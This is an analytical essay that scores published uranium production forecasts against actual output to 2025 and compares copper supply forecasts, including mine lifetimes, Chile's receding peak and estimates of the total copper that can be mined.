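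These lives are probably somewhat too long, because mills do not recover all the copper in the ore. If the tonnages are for copper in the ground and every mine recovers 83% of it, as Sierra Gorda does, the reserve-based life falls to about 20–24 years.

Mine lifetimes calculated from resources are longer than those calculated from reserves, mainly because a working mine's resource, if it includes the reserve, is usually larger than the reserve, and both are divided by the same yearly output. Deposit size does not seem to explain the gap, since the deposits in the larger group contain slightly less copper on average (1.3 Mt compared with 1.6 Mt).

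A forecaster cannot apply the ten-year rule for uranium to copper, because mining the 640.9 Mt of copper reserves in ten years would require 64 Mt a year, more than twice the limit that Northey and colleagues estimated.

Published scenarios suggest that demand for newly mined copper could reach the reserve-based limit on production by about mid-century, but not the resource-based limit. Northey and colleagues concluded that production might still meet demand if resources are converted into reserves and then into mines. They considered it overoptimistic to assume that every deposit could operate at once, and they did not account for shortages of workers, equipment, energy and capital, or for social and environmental limits. Their figures are upper limits on output, not forecasts of when it will peak.

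### Records of openings and closures

Taylor's rule and the copper estimate compare ore with capacity, so they indicate how long mines should last at planned or present production rates. To measure how long mines actually last, researchers need opening and closing dates for many mines, including those that failed early.

The *Open database on global coal and metal mine production* (2022), from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, covers 1,171 mines in 80 countries. It includes reserves data and each mine's output for 2000–2021, so researchers could use it to study how long mines stay at plateau production. But 22 years is short compared with mine lifetimes, and many of the mines opened before 2000 or were still producing at the end of 2021.

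The Kaplan-Meier method can handle both problems if the opening dates are available. A mine that opened in 1980 and first appears in the data in 2000 should enter the count at age 20, because it would not be in the data if it had closed at age 15. Counting it from age zero would overstate how long mines survive.

A similar bias affects any list of mines open on a single date. Suppose that companies open equal numbers of ten-year and 30-year mines every year. The average life of a new mine is 20 years. But at any moment three quarters of the open mines are 30-year mines, because these stay open three times as long. The average life of the open mines is therefore 25 years. An industry survey of working mines will overstate the life of the typical new mine in the same way, even if every owner reports accurately.

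The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Mines Data Set* lists the coal, metal and non-metal mines the agency has tracked since 1970 and records whether each is active, abandoned or not producing. These categories help to separate closure from suspension, but a mine's current status does not show how often it stopped and restarted.

Restarts are common enough to affect estimates of how long mines last. Of 947 principal mines that operated in Canada between 1950 and 2022, 84 had opened and closed more than once, and 18% were still open at the end of the period. If researchers treat each restart as a new mine, a mine that restarted once counts as two mines with shorter lives. If they count from the first opening to the last closing, the mine's life includes its idle years. By that count, Eagle Point lasted 22 years, including about four when it was idle.

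## How the uranium forecasts compare with production by country

Dittmar expected several large mines to close much earlier than they did. A forecast of total output can still be accurate if other mines produce less than expected by the same amount. Production figures up to 2025 show how far these errors cancelled out, both worldwide and within each country.

### Rules for the comparison

A fair test uses the figures forecasters published at the time. Dittmar's date from June 2011, the World Nuclear Association's and the Red Book's from their 2009 editions, and the Energy Watch Group's from 2006. The Association has issued several newer forecasts, but using those instead would give it the benefit of hindsight.

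All figures here are in tonnes of uranium metal and count the whole output of each mine. Companies often report only their own share. According to World Nuclear News, Kazatomprom's mines produced 25,839 tU in 2025, but the company's share was 35.15 million pounds of uranium oxide, or about 13.5 kt of uranium. Dittmar had predicted 12 ± 2 kt for Kazakhstan that year. The company's share falls within that range, so using it by mistake would make his forecast look correct, when the mines' full output was well above it.

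Production capability is not a prediction of output, so it needs a separate comparison, as do upper limits. Output above or below a best guess counts as an error, but only output above an upper limit does, so a forecaster can always avoid error by setting the limit very high. Dittmar described his figures as upper limits but also used their central values to date the peak, so they should be tested both as limits and as best guesses.

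The baseline is a no-change forecast, which assumes that every country keeps producing as much as it did in 2010, for a world total of 53.7 kt. It requires no knowledge of mining, so another method adds something to the 2010 figures only if its forecasts are more accurate.

The score is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between forecast and output regardless of direction:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |forecast − output|

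Where a forecaster gave a range, the score uses the midpoint.

### Which production figures to trust

The World Nuclear Association publishes uranium production by country up to 2024 and warns that its figures may change. Its table has at least one error. For 2021 it lists 47,805 tonnes of uranium but only 46,374 tonnes of uranium oxide, although the oxide weighs about 18% more than the uranium in it. The oxide figure should almost certainly be 56,374 tonnes.

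The difference between the figures for 2024 is more important. The Association gives 60,213 tU and the 2026 Red Book gives 61,924 tU, almost 3% more. The figures for 2023 were nearly the same, at 54,433 tU from the Association and 54,345 tU from the Nuclear Energy Agency, according to American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *Uranium supply and demand*.

Kazakhstan probably does not account for the gap in 2024, because the Association's figure for the country matches the 23,270 tonnes that Usmanova (2026), in *Kazakhstan sees significant growth in uranium output in 2025*, reports from Kazatomprom. But the Association has to estimate output in Uzbekistan, China, India, South Africa and Ukraine. Those estimates total about 6,600 tonnes, and if they were about a quarter too low, that would explain the whole gap.

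World Nuclear News, citing the same Red Book, reported that output in 2024 was the "highest since 2006". That cannot be right, because the world produced only about 39.6 kt in 2006 and over 60 kt in 2015. The year is probably a misprint for 2016. World Nuclear News' *Uranium resources adequate but investment needed* gives the 2018 Red Book's figures as 62,071 tU for 2016, slightly above the 2024 figure, and 59,342 tU for 2017. On the Association's figures, output was last above the 2024 level in 2016 and 2017, though in 2017 by only 0.2 kt.

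The only world total for 2025 is a trade estimate of 63.9 kt, published in GlobeNewswire's *Uranium Mining Industry Report 2026* (2026). Some of its parts look doubtful. Mining Technology, which gives the same growth rate for the world, reports a 4.8% rise in Canadian output in 2025. But the Cigar Lake and McArthur River mines together produced 34.2 million pounds (about 13.2 kt), 8% less than Canada produced in 2024. To close the gap, the McClean Lake mine, which reopened in June, would have had to produce almost 2 kt in half a year. Mining Technology gives 1,316 tonnes for the United States, while the official figure for mine output in World Nuclear News is 534 tonnes.

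Other parts of the forecast may be too low. Mining Technology forecasts that Namibian output will grow by 9.4%, but Navoiyuran (2026) reported growth of about 22% in the first ten months. Navoiyuran's own uranium output in Uzbekistan rose by 35%, according to Metal Ukraine.

These errors seem to offset each other. We can estimate the world total by using the reported figures for Kazakhstan, Canada and the United States, and assuming that production stayed at its 2024 level everywhere else except Namibia and Uzbekistan. The total is then 62.6 kt if production grew by 9.4% in Namibia and not at all in Uzbekistan, and 64.9 kt if it grew at the higher rates in both. The trade estimate is near the middle of this range, so it is good enough for measuring forecast errors of 10 or 20 kt.

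### World output in 2015, 2020 and 2025

The table gives each forecast in kt, with its error in brackets. A plus sign means that the forecast was too high.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 60.3 | 47.7 | 63.9 | |
| Dittmar, 2011 | 58 (−2.3) | 56 (+8.3) | 54 (−9.9) | 6.8 |
| No change from 2010 | 53.7 (−6.6) | 53.7 (+6.0) | 53.7 (−10.2) | 7.6 |
| 50 kt plus half of new capability | 69.5 (+9.2) | 74.5 (+26.8) | 66 (+2.1) | 12.7 |
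| Energy Watch Group, 2006 | 64 (+3.7) | 70 (+22.3) | 79 (+15.1) | 13.7 |
| World Nuclear Association, 2009 | 70 (+9.7) | 80 (+32.3) | 85 (+21.1) | 21.0 |
| Capability × 0.75 | 81.5 (+21.2) | 90 (+42.3) | 78.5 (+14.6) | 26.0 |

Dittmar's forecast was the most accurate, with about a third of the Association's average error. His lead over the no-change forecast was much smaller, at 0.8 kt, and came from 2015, only four years after he wrote. In 2020 the no-change forecast was closer, and in 2025 the two were almost equally wrong.

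That lead does not depend on the trade estimate, because both forecasts were well below output in 2025 and a more accurate figure would change both errors by the same amount. The Association's forecast was well above output, and no plausible revision to the estimate would make it accurate.

The older forecasters did not know how fast Kazakhstan's output would grow between 2005 and 2010, so it is fairer to compare each forecast with a baseline that holds world output constant at the last level they could have known. The Energy Watch Group was writing when the world produced about 42 kt a year. Holding that figure constant would have given an average error of 15.3 kt, slightly worse than the group's 13.7 kt. The Association could have used 2008 output of about 44 kt, which would have given an average error of 13.3 kt, well below its actual 21 kt.

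Much of the Association's error came from forecasting more uranium than reactors needed, which has little to do with how long mines last. The World Nuclear Association puts mine output in 2020 at 74% of demand, which implies demand of about 64.5 kt. The 2009 forecast of 80 kt was 15.5 kt above that demand, and actual output was 16.8 kt below it. In 2015 demand was about 61.6 kt, so the forecast would have been 8.4 kt too high even if mines had met all of it. The Association's list of mines may have been a fair account of what companies could build, but there was too little demand for that much uranium.

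Three years is a small sample, and 2020 was unusual because the pandemic interrupted mining. Interpolating between the forecast dates gives a figure for every year from 2015 to 2025. Over these eleven years, the average error is 4.8 kt for Dittmar, 5.3 kt for the no-change forecast and 22.6 kt for the Association. The ranking is the same as in the three-year comparison, and Dittmar's lead over the no-change forecast is even smaller.

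From 2015 to 2025, the world's mines produced about 617 kt of uranium. Dittmar's interpolated figures for those years add up to 616 kt, and the Association's add up to 865 kt. Dittmar's total was close because his yearly errors largely cancelled out. His figures were too low from 2015 to 2017, too high in each of the next six years, and too low again in 2024 and 2025. He predicted a slow, steady decline, but output fell by a quarter and then recovered.

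### Country errors that cancelled out

The agreement is much worse for individual countries. The first three columns of the next table give Dittmar's errors in kt. The 2025 figures for Australia and Russia use 2024 output, and the 2025 figure for "all others" is the remainder of the trade estimate, so these three rows are provisional.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Mean absolute error, Dittmar | Mean absolute error, no change |
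|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | −1.6 | −2.5 | −13.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Canada | −4.3 | +6.1 | −3.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Australia | −1.7 | −0.2 | +1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Russia | +2.9 | +3.2 | +6.3 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| All others | +2.3 | +1.7 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| World | −2.3 | +8.3 | −9.9 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Country errors added up, ignoring direction | 12.8 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

Dittmar's forecast of world production in 2015 was off by only 2.3 kt, but his errors by country added up to 12.8 kt. Kazakhstan, Canada and Australia produced 7.6 kt more than he expected, and Russia and the remaining countries produced 5.2 kt less. The no-change forecast's errors by country added up to 12.0 kt in 2015, 9.9 kt in 2020 and 14.6 kt in 2025, less than Dittmar's in each year. Its average error was also smaller than his in every row of the table except the world total.

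Dittmar's forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change, and Russia accounted for two thirds of the difference. He did not use the ten-year rule there. He expected Russian output to rise from 3.6 to 6 kt when the Elkon mine opened around 2015, and then to 9 kt. Elkon has not opened, and Russian output has fallen below 3 kt. Dittmar had criticised the industry for treating planned mines as firm, but he made the same mistake with Elkon.

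In Canada, he assumed that Cigar Lake, after many delays, would start around 2017. It started in 2014 and helped lift Canadian output to 13.3 kt in 2015, when he had forecast 9 ± 1 kt. By 2020 his forecast was too high, because McArthur River was idle and Cigar Lake had stopped for part of the year. To get that year right, a forecaster would have had to foresee a price slump and a pandemic. The no-change forecast for 2020 was almost as far off.

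Australia produced 6.2 kt in 2020, very close to the 6 kt he had forecast, but the mix of mines was different. Olympic Dam and Ranger, which he had expected to stop around 2015, were both still operating.

His assumption that all other countries together would hold steady at about 17 kt was also fairly accurate. They produced 14.7 kt in 2015 and 15.3 kt in both 2020 and 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, Namibia's output rose from 3.0 to 7.3 kt, which roughly offset declines from 4.1 to 1.0 kt in Niger and from 1.3 to 0.3 kt in the United States.

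Adding up the years from 2015 to 2025 shows how he arrived at almost the right world total:

| Production 2015–2025 | Dittmar's forecast | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 187 kt | 249 kt | −62 kt |
| Canada | 107 kt | 109 kt | −2 kt |
| Australia | 60 kt | 60 kt | 0 |
| Russia | 75 kt | 31 kt | +44 kt |
| All others | 187 kt | 168 kt | +19 kt |
| World | 616 kt | 617 kt | −1 kt |

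Dittmar underestimated Kazakhstan by 62 kt and overestimated Russia and the other countries by 63 kt. Nothing in his method made these errors likely to cancel out. If Elkon had opened as he expected and nothing else had changed, the world total would have been about 44 kt above his forecast.

The close match for Canada is also partly luck, because production at the McArthur River mine was suspended in 2018. The mine produced 6.2 kt in 2017. At that rate it would have added about 25 kt from 2018 to 2021, and Canada's total would have been nearly a quarter higher than the forecast.

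### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the most important test of the ten-year rule, because it is by far the largest producer and its forecast output falls early under the rule. The table compares its actual output with Dittmar's forecast and with the production capability it reported for the 2009 Red Book. The forecast and capability figures for 2016, 2022 and 2024 are interpolated.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
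|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dittmar's forecast | 22 kt | 21 kt | 17 kt | 15 kt | 13 kt | 12 kt |
| Capability, 2009 Red Book | 28 kt | 27 kt | 24 kt | 20 kt | 16 kt | 14 kt |
| Output | 23.6 kt | 24.7 kt | 19.5 kt | 21.2 kt | 23.3 kt | 25.8 kt |

Until 2020 Dittmar's forecast for Kazakhstan looked defensible. Output exceeded it by only 2.5 kt that year and had fallen since 2016, as he expected. The gap then widened, and in 2025 Kazakhstan produced more than twice what he had forecast. The error of 13.8 kt was almost seven times the 2 kt he had allowed.

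Capability figures are normally well above output, but Kazakh output has exceeded the old projection since 2022 and was 85% above it in 2025. Dittmar had noted that his forecast and the Red Book's were "in the same ballpark", although his showed decline about five years earlier. That agreement could reasonably have reassured him in 2011, but in hindsight it was weak support for his forecast, because both sets of figures seem to have left out much of the ore that companies later developed.

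Kazatomprom's own outlook was more accurate. Output stayed between 19.5 and 24.7 kt from 2015 to 2024, and passed the company's 2011 ceiling of 25 kt only in 2025. If Dittmar had extended his 22 kt plateau beyond 2015, his average error for Kazakhstan would have been 2.7 kt instead of 6.0 kt. His world forecast for 2025 would have been 64 kt, almost exactly the trade estimate. His world forecast for 2020 would have been less accurate, at 61 kt, but the average error of his world forecasts over the three years would still have fallen from 6.8 to 5.2 kt.

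Kazakhstan's total output doesn't show whether individual deposits lasted more than ten years, because it can stay high if old deposits keep producing or if companies open new ones. World Nuclear News reported that the growth in 2025 came mainly from the Budenovskoye joint venture, which is still building up to full output. The record does contradict the combination of a ten-year deposit life and too few replacements. Dittmar took his start-up dates from a published list, and such a list leaves out deposits that nobody has yet decided to mine. Leaving them out makes a forecast show a decline sooner when the assumed mine life is shorter.

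Kazakhstan's uranium output was still rising in 2026, reaching 13,291 tonnes in the first half, up from 12,242 a year earlier (Reuters, *Kazakhstan’s H1 uranium output up 9% year-on-year*, 2026). That was already more than Dittmar expected for the whole year. To reach the bottom of its annual target range, 27,500 tonnes, Kazatomprom would have to produce about 14,200 tonnes in the second half, 4.5% more than in the second half of 2025.

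### Upper limits and capability

If Dittmar's error estimates are standard deviations, about ten of his 15 country forecasts should be within one standard deviation of actual production, but only five are. Four forecasts (Canada in 2015 and 2020, and Kazakhstan and Russia in 2025) miss by more than twice the stated error, when fewer than one such miss would be expected. He was much too confident about individual countries, even where he admitted to having little data.

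His figures are more accurate when read as upper limits. World output was below his 95% limit of 66 kt in both 2015 and 2020. The estimate for 2025, 63.9 kt, is just below that year's limit of 64 kt, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 62.6 to 64.9 kt, so it is unclear whether output stayed below the limit.

Thirteen of the 15 country limits, again set at twice the stated error, held. Canada produced 13.3 kt in 2015, against a limit of 11 kt, and Kazakhstan produced 25.8 kt in 2025, against a limit of 16 kt. Canada also clearly exceeded his ceiling of 11 kt a year in 2016, 2017, 2024 and 2025. He relied most on depletion in his forecasts for these two countries. The limits that held were mostly for countries where he had assumed steady output or counted on new mines.

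Of the other forecasters, the Energy Watch Group gave upper figures of 65, 72 and 88 kt, which output never exceeded. Output was 4.7, 24.3 and 24.1 kt below them, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

For the Red Book, the useful comparison is output as a share of the capability projected in 2009:

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, existing and committed centres | 63% | 49% | 80% |
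| World, with planned and prospective centres | 49% | 34% | 50% |
| Canada, existing and committed centres | 75% | 22% | 75% |
| Kazakhstan | 84% | 81% | 185% |

No fixed correction would have worked. Multiplying by 0.75 works only for Canada in 2015 and 2025. The world share is high in 2025 because the capability figures fall after 2020 as old mines drop out, not because governments had become more realistic. Adding half of new capability to 50 kt gave 66 kt for 2025, the best result of any method for that year, but the same formula was 26.8 kt too high for 2020. It probably came close in 2025 because the missing closures and missing new mines happened to balance.

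### Did production peak in 2015?

World output reached 63.2 kt in 2016 before it fell. Dittmar had forecast a peak "around the year 2015", so in 2021 his forecast would have looked accurate to within a year for the date of the peak and to within about 5 kt for its height.

But by 2024 output had recovered four fifths of the decline, and the estimate for 2025 is 0.7 kt above the 2016 figure. That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so 2025 may or may not have set a new high. If Kazakhstan reaches the low end of its target range for 2026 and production elsewhere is unchanged, the world total will rise by another 1.7 kt, which would put it above the 2016 figure even if the lowest estimate for 2025 is correct.

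The forecast was also wrong about the direction of change. Dittmar said that output would fall by about 0.5 kt a year between 2015 and 2025, but the best estimate is that it was 3.6 kt higher in 2025 than in 2015. The recovery after 2020 is hard to reconcile with a world peak caused by depletion.

None of the recent figures is a record. Dittmar put output at almost 70 kt in 1980 and 1981, and above 60 kt from 1978 to 1986. The forecasts compared here were therefore all about whether output would return to its earlier level, and the Association expected it to pass that level by 2015. GlobalData's *Global Uranium Mining to 2035* predicts 70.4 kt for 2026, which would match or beat the old peak. This looks too high because it requires an increase of 6.5 kt in one year, while Kazatomprom's target allows for at most 3.2 kt and Cameco's targets for its two Canadian mines imply little or no growth.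 Cameco's share of Canadian output was 5% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to World Nuclear News.

It is too early to judge the Association's forecast that uranium production would peak in 2025. The peak production it forecast was wrong by 21 kt, and the date will also be wrong if output keeps growing.

Dittmar also predicted that if demand for uranium grew by 1% a year, shortages and higher prices would follow within five years. Demand did not grow that fast. It was about 61.6 kt in 2015, below both the 71.5 kt he projected for 1% growth and the 65 kt he projected if nuclear power slowly shrank. In 2016 mines supplied 99.9% of what reactors needed, according to World Nuclear News, and the price was near its lowest point. Dittmar had identified a real constraint on supply but expected it to affect buyers too soon.

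### The bets between Dittmar and Brian Wang

Before he published the ten-year forecast, Dittmar made a series of bets on uranium output with Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog Next Big Future. For world production, Dittmar chose 45 kt for every year. Wang chose 56 kt for 2010 and raised his figure by 4 kt a year, to 88 kt for 2018. Wang won each year that output was above the midpoint between their figures, and Dittmar won if it was below.

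| | Wang's figure | Midpoint | World output | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 56 kt | 50.5 kt | 53.7 kt | Wang |
| 2011 | 60 kt | 52.5 kt | 53.5 kt | Wang |
| 2012 | 64 kt | 54.5 kt | 58.5 kt | Wang |
| 2013 | 68 kt | 56.5 kt | 59.3 kt | Wang |
| 2014 | 72 kt | 58.5 kt | 56.0 kt | Dittmar |
| 2015 | 76 kt | 60.5 kt | 60.3 kt | Dittmar, narrowly |
| 2016 | 80 kt | 62.5 kt | 63.2 kt | Wang, narrowly |
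| 2017 | 84 kt | 64.5 kt | 60.5 kt | Dittmar |
| 2018 | 88 kt | 66.5 kt | 54.2 kt | Dittmar |

On the Association's current figures, Wang won five years and Dittmar four, but small revisions could reverse two of those results. Output in 2015 was 60,342 tU, 158 tonnes below the midpoint, and the Association revises its figures by more than that. Wang would have won that year if the published figure had been slightly higher when the bet fell due. The Red Book is not precise enough to settle the result. Its 2016 figure was 3% above its 2015 figure, and after rounding, that puts 2015 output between about 60,000 and 60,600 tU, a range that includes the midpoint.

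The outcome of the bet for 2016 depends on the source, because the Association's figure of 63,207 tU is above the midpoint of 62,500 and the Red Book's 62,071 is below it. Using the Red Book figure for that year changes the overall score to five to four in Dittmar's favor.

Under the midpoint rule, the closer forecast wins even when both are far off, as they were here. World output never fell as low as 45 kt in these years, and it never reached Wang's figure. The average error was 12.7 kt for Dittmar and 14.3 kt for Wang, compared with 7.7 kt for a constant forecast of 50 kt, roughly the output of 2009.

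Dittmar won the later bets mostly because Wang's figures rose. By 2018, Dittmar would still have won if output had been 12 kt higher, even though his figure would then have been 21 kt too low. His 2011 forecast was much more accurate than his bets over the same period. Its figure for 2015 was 58 kt, 13 kt more than he had bet on, largely because by 2011 he had accepted that Kazakhstan's growth was real.

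## Whether copper and coal forecasts erred in the same way

World mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper and 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, compared with about 64,000 tonnes of uranium. Copper and coal come from so many mines that suspending one, as Cameco did with its McArthur River uranium mine, affects total production much less. If unexpected events at single mines had caused most of the errors in uranium forecasts, copper and coal forecasts should have been more accurate. Some were, but lists of planned copper mines again overstated future production, and several forecasts put the peak of coal production too early.

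### The 2014 copper forecast

Northey, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling future copper ore grade decline*, used GeRS-DeMo, the model that opens idealised mines until they exhaust a fixed resource. Their total of 2,097 Mt combined past production with the resources that mining companies had reported, assuming that 85% of the copper was recoverable. Chile had about a third (684 Mt), followed by the United States (254 Mt), Peru (165 Mt), the former Soviet Union (133 Mt) and Australia (130 Mt). According to Nickless and colleagues, output would peak in 2030 at 25.3 Mt a year.

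Other accounts of the team's work give later dates. *Resources and Supply-Demand over the Very Long Term*, a conference abstract by Giurco, Mohr and Mudd, puts the peak "before 2040". *Is Copper entering crisis mode?* (2014), a LastTechAge blog post about the same projection, gives about 2040 for the same total. The writer Alice Friedemann quotes a 2014 article in *Science* that puts the peak in the late 2030s. The forecast is therefore best read as a peak between 2030 and 2040.

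So far, output has followed the projected path. Mines produced 18.3 Mt in 2013, according to KPMG (2014). Reaching the projected 25.3 Mt in 2030 would take steady growth of 1.9% a year, which gives 23 Mt in 2025, about what mines produced. But a forecast of steady growth with no peak would have been just as accurate. The forecast decline is still untested. By the end of 2025 the world had mined about 910 Mt, or 43% of the assumed total, and at the present rate it will pass the halfway point around 2031.

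One version of the forecast has already failed. The team halved the copper available for mining as a rough allowance for social and environmental limits, which brought the peak forward to the early 2020s, but output has kept growing since then. The versions that assumed more copper cannot be tested yet. Assuming 50% more moved the peak to about 2045, twice as much to 2050, and four times as much to 2075.

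Some of the national totals also look too low. The forecast put the Democratic Republic of Congo's total at 66 Mt, including everything already mined, but the USGS now lists reserves of about 80 Mt there. Congolese output rose from about 1.2 Mt in 2018 to 3.3 Mt in 2024, which accounts for most of the growth in world output over that period. Forecasters similarly underestimated the growth of Kazakhstan's uranium output.

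Mine life has less influence here than in Dittmar's forecast, because a longer life adds no copper to the fixed total. An error in the total is therefore more likely to make the forecast wrong than an error in the life of a typical mine.

### Chile's receding peak

Chile is the largest copper producer, and its output reached a high of about 5.8 Mt in 2018. In 2025 it was about 7% lower, at roughly 5.4 Mt. Cochilco, the state copper commission, has repeatedly forecast a new peak several years ahead:

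| Cochilco outlook | Peak year | Output at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020s | 2028 | 7.62 Mt |
| One year later | 2030 | 7.14 Mt |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 6.07 Mt |
| January 2026 | 2033 | 6.06 Mt |

The forecast peak for Chilean copper production has fallen by a fifth. Metals Mine's *Chile mine delays to slow copper growth; peak seen lower, later* attributes the first revision to late projects. Creamer Media (2025) reported that Cochilco then adopted a more realistic method, whose results also replaced an earlier forecast of 6.43 Mt for 2034. A Cochilco analyst blamed ageing mines for the decline expected after 2027, but thought output could reach about 7 Mt in 2034 in the best case.

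A year later the commission lowered its forecast for every year from 2026 to 2031, as Kitco's *Chile delays copper output peak, cuts short-term forecasts* (2026) reported. The new forecast for 2027 is 5.97 Mt, which would still require Chile to raise output by about 10% in two years.

Chile is far from exhausting its known copper. *Future Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Copper Mining* (Mudd, Weng and colleagues, 2012) listed 658 Mt of Chilean resources. If 85% of that is recoverable, the 684 Mt total in the 2014 forecast implies that Chile had already mined about 125 Mt. Adding output since then brings the amount mined to about 200 Mt, or 30% of the total. A single Hubbert curve peaks at the halfway point, so it would not have shown a decline this early.

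Low prices do not explain the fall either, because copper was much more expensive in 2025 than in 2018. The more likely cause is that old mines are producing less while their replacements open late. Friedemann also lists water shortages, falling ore grades, higher taxes and uncertainty about regulation. Depletion can therefore reduce output at individual mines even when a country has plenty of copper left, and this decline cannot be predicted from a national resource total.

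Cochilco still expects Chile's copper output to exceed its 2018 level. Given Cochilco's forecasting record, this is weak evidence that 2018 was not the peak, but seven years of lower output do not prove that it was.

### Lists of copper mines

The error in Chile's forecasts resembles the one in the Red Book's production capability. Batten reported in *Peru to lead the way on new copper supply* that the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, expected the world's copper mines to reach 28.3 Mt a year by 2017, based on existing mines and announced projects. Mines produced only 20.4 Mt in 2018, which is 72% of that figure and close to the 75% that Dittmar used to correct uranium capability.

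Part of the gap existed from the start. The group's figure was 34% above its starting level, so that level must have been about 21 Mt, but mines produced only 18.3 Mt in 2013. The list seems to have measured how much mines could produce rather than how much they were likely to produce. The rest of the gap came from projects that opened late or not at all, and from existing mines that produced less than planned.

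For years further ahead, such project lists tend to leave out too much. In January 2025 Cochilco expected Chile to produce 27.3% of the world's copper in 2034, when Chilean output would be below its 6.07 Mt peak. That implies world output of less than 22.2 Mt, which is lower than today's. The forecast decline probably reflects how few projects have been named for the 2030s more than a shortage of copper.

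Two forecasts of Australian copper production, published in the same year, show that opening mines faster gives a higher peak and an earlier end. Giurco and colleagues projected a peak of 1.2 Mt in 2024. Mudd and colleagues used the same model with different resource data and projected a peak of about 2.35 Mt in 2033. In their forecast, mines exhaust nearly all of Australia's copper by about 2070, whereas the chart in Giurco and colleagues' study extends to 2170.

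Australian mines have recently produced about 0.8 Mt of copper a year, well below either peak. Mudd and colleagues assumed that companies would eventually develop every known deposit, but noted that BHP Billiton had just postponed its expansion of Olympic Dam indefinitely. Olympic Dam had the ore but did not produce the planned output, as also happened at the Elkon uranium mine in Russia.

### Why one copper peak comes in 2030 and another in 2086

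*Copper Mining and Vehicle Electrification* (Cathles, 2024), a report for the International Energy Forum, forecasts that copper production will peak at 48.7 Mt a year in 2086. Cathles extended past production along a Hubbert curve with total production of 6,598 Mt, three times the total in the 2014 forecast.

That larger total explains almost all of the difference. By 2018 the world had mined 757 Mt and was producing 20.4 Mt a year. A Hubbert curve starting from those figures peaks in about 2085 with Cathles's total, but around 2032, at about 22 Mt a year, with a total of 2,097 Mt. Output has already passed 22 Mt a year, so a simple Hubbert curve with the smaller total no longer fits, although the GeRS-DeMo forecast still does.

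The smaller total covers only copper that companies have found and reported. Nickless and colleagues cite a USGS estimate that undiscovered deposits hold another 3,500 Mt. Adding this to 2,097 Mt gives a total, before any losses in mining, of about 5,600 Mt, much closer to Cathles's figure. The choice between 2030 and 2086 therefore depends mostly on whether the forecaster counts undiscovered copper.

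Past production is a poor guide to that choice. Rustad (2011), in *Peak Nothing*, pointed out that when miners have extracted only a small part of a resource, Hubbert's curve looks like ordinary exponential growth. He found no sign of a finite total in the production records of lithium, helium and the rare earths. Miners have extracted a slightly larger share of copper, but if Cathles's total is right, production divided by the amount already mined should have fallen by only about 11% from its starting value by 2018. Wars, recessions and price changes could easily hide or exaggerate such a small change.

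*Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* tests whether the total amount of recoverable copper can be estimated from the falling grade of its ore. It warns that the formula with the highest correlation to past data may not be the best guide to the future.

Cathles's curve reaches 37.1 Mt in 2050 and would change little before then if the total that can be mined were somewhat different. But it would change if that total were only 2,097 Mt, because the world would have mined about 1,660 Mt, or four fifths of it, by 2050.

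His estimate of how many new mines this growth requires depends heavily on mine life. Meeting ordinary demand in 2050, without a faster switch to electric vehicles, would take 35 new mines, each producing 0.472 Mt a year, the average of today's ten largest. But he assumed that every mine open in 2018 would still produce at the same rate in 2050. If those mines lasted 30 years and their ages were evenly spread, all of them would close by 2048. Replacing their 20.4 Mt a year would take another 43 mines of that size, for a total of 78. To meet the same demand, companies would then have to open two or three large mines a year instead of one.

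Cathles also cites a study of scheduled closures and projects at known stages of permitting. It shows output rising until 2025 and then falling back to about its 2018 level by 2030. His own curve differs because he assumes that companies will keep finding and opening mines as they have in the past, while the study includes only existing mines and identified projects.

### Demand, technology and new discoveries

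S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) forecasts that copper demand will rise from 28 Mt in 2025 to 42 Mt in 2040. These figures include recycled metal, so they are not directly comparable with mine output. Without a large expansion, supply in 2040 would be about 32 Mt, 10 Mt short of demand, because old mines would decline while power grids, electric vehicles and data centres used more copper.

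The forecast shortfall comes from adding demand growth to the decline of existing mines, then counting new projects according to how likely they are to open. It does not depend on a total for all the copper that can ever be mined. Several large mining companies, including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan, supported the study and would benefit from faster permits and higher prices, though S&P Global says its analysis is independent. The uranium record suggests a further reason for caution, since industry cannot use 10 Mt more copper than is supplied, and higher prices would have to close the gap.

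Philibert and Arndt (2025), in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, argue that technology can prevent a copper shortage. Mining companies have learned to work poorer ore without using much more energy, and known resources have grown even as mines have extracted more. Philibert and Arndt expect further innovation to keep the energy needed per tonne from rising, and higher prices to add more ore.

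Falling ore grades have not stopped copper production from growing so far. Mudd and colleagues give grades above 10% copper for Australian ore in the mid-1800s and around 8% for Canadian ore. Both are now below 1%. Yet world output grew by about 2.75% a year for more than a century, and the price after inflation generally fell. This record does not show that the next fall in grade will be as easy to overcome.

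The disagreement between Ifri and S&P Global is not mainly about demand. In the Ifri study, Philibert and Arndt cite forecasts that copper consumption will double by 2050, which is about 2.6% a year from 2023, while S&P Global's forecast works out at 2.7%. They also accept that mining may grow too slowly and call this one of the real risks to the energy transition. They are more optimistic about how much copper companies can eventually mine than about how soon.

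Cathles, who commented on a draft of the Ifri study, similarly thinks there is plenty of copper but gives reasons to doubt that companies can develop it quickly. Mines that opened between 2019 and 2022 had taken an average of 23 years to go from discovery to production. Only 16 of the 224 deposits found since 1990 date from the most recent decade, although exploration budgets had risen three- or fourfold since 2005.

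The discovery figures probably make the slowdown look worse than it is. A deposit may need years of drilling to show that it is large enough to count, so the latest decade always looks poor at first. This is a form of right-censoring, like the unfinished lives of Dittmar's uranium deposits. The 23-year wait from discovery to production is harder to dismiss. If it continues, a deposit found in 2026 will not produce copper until about 2049.

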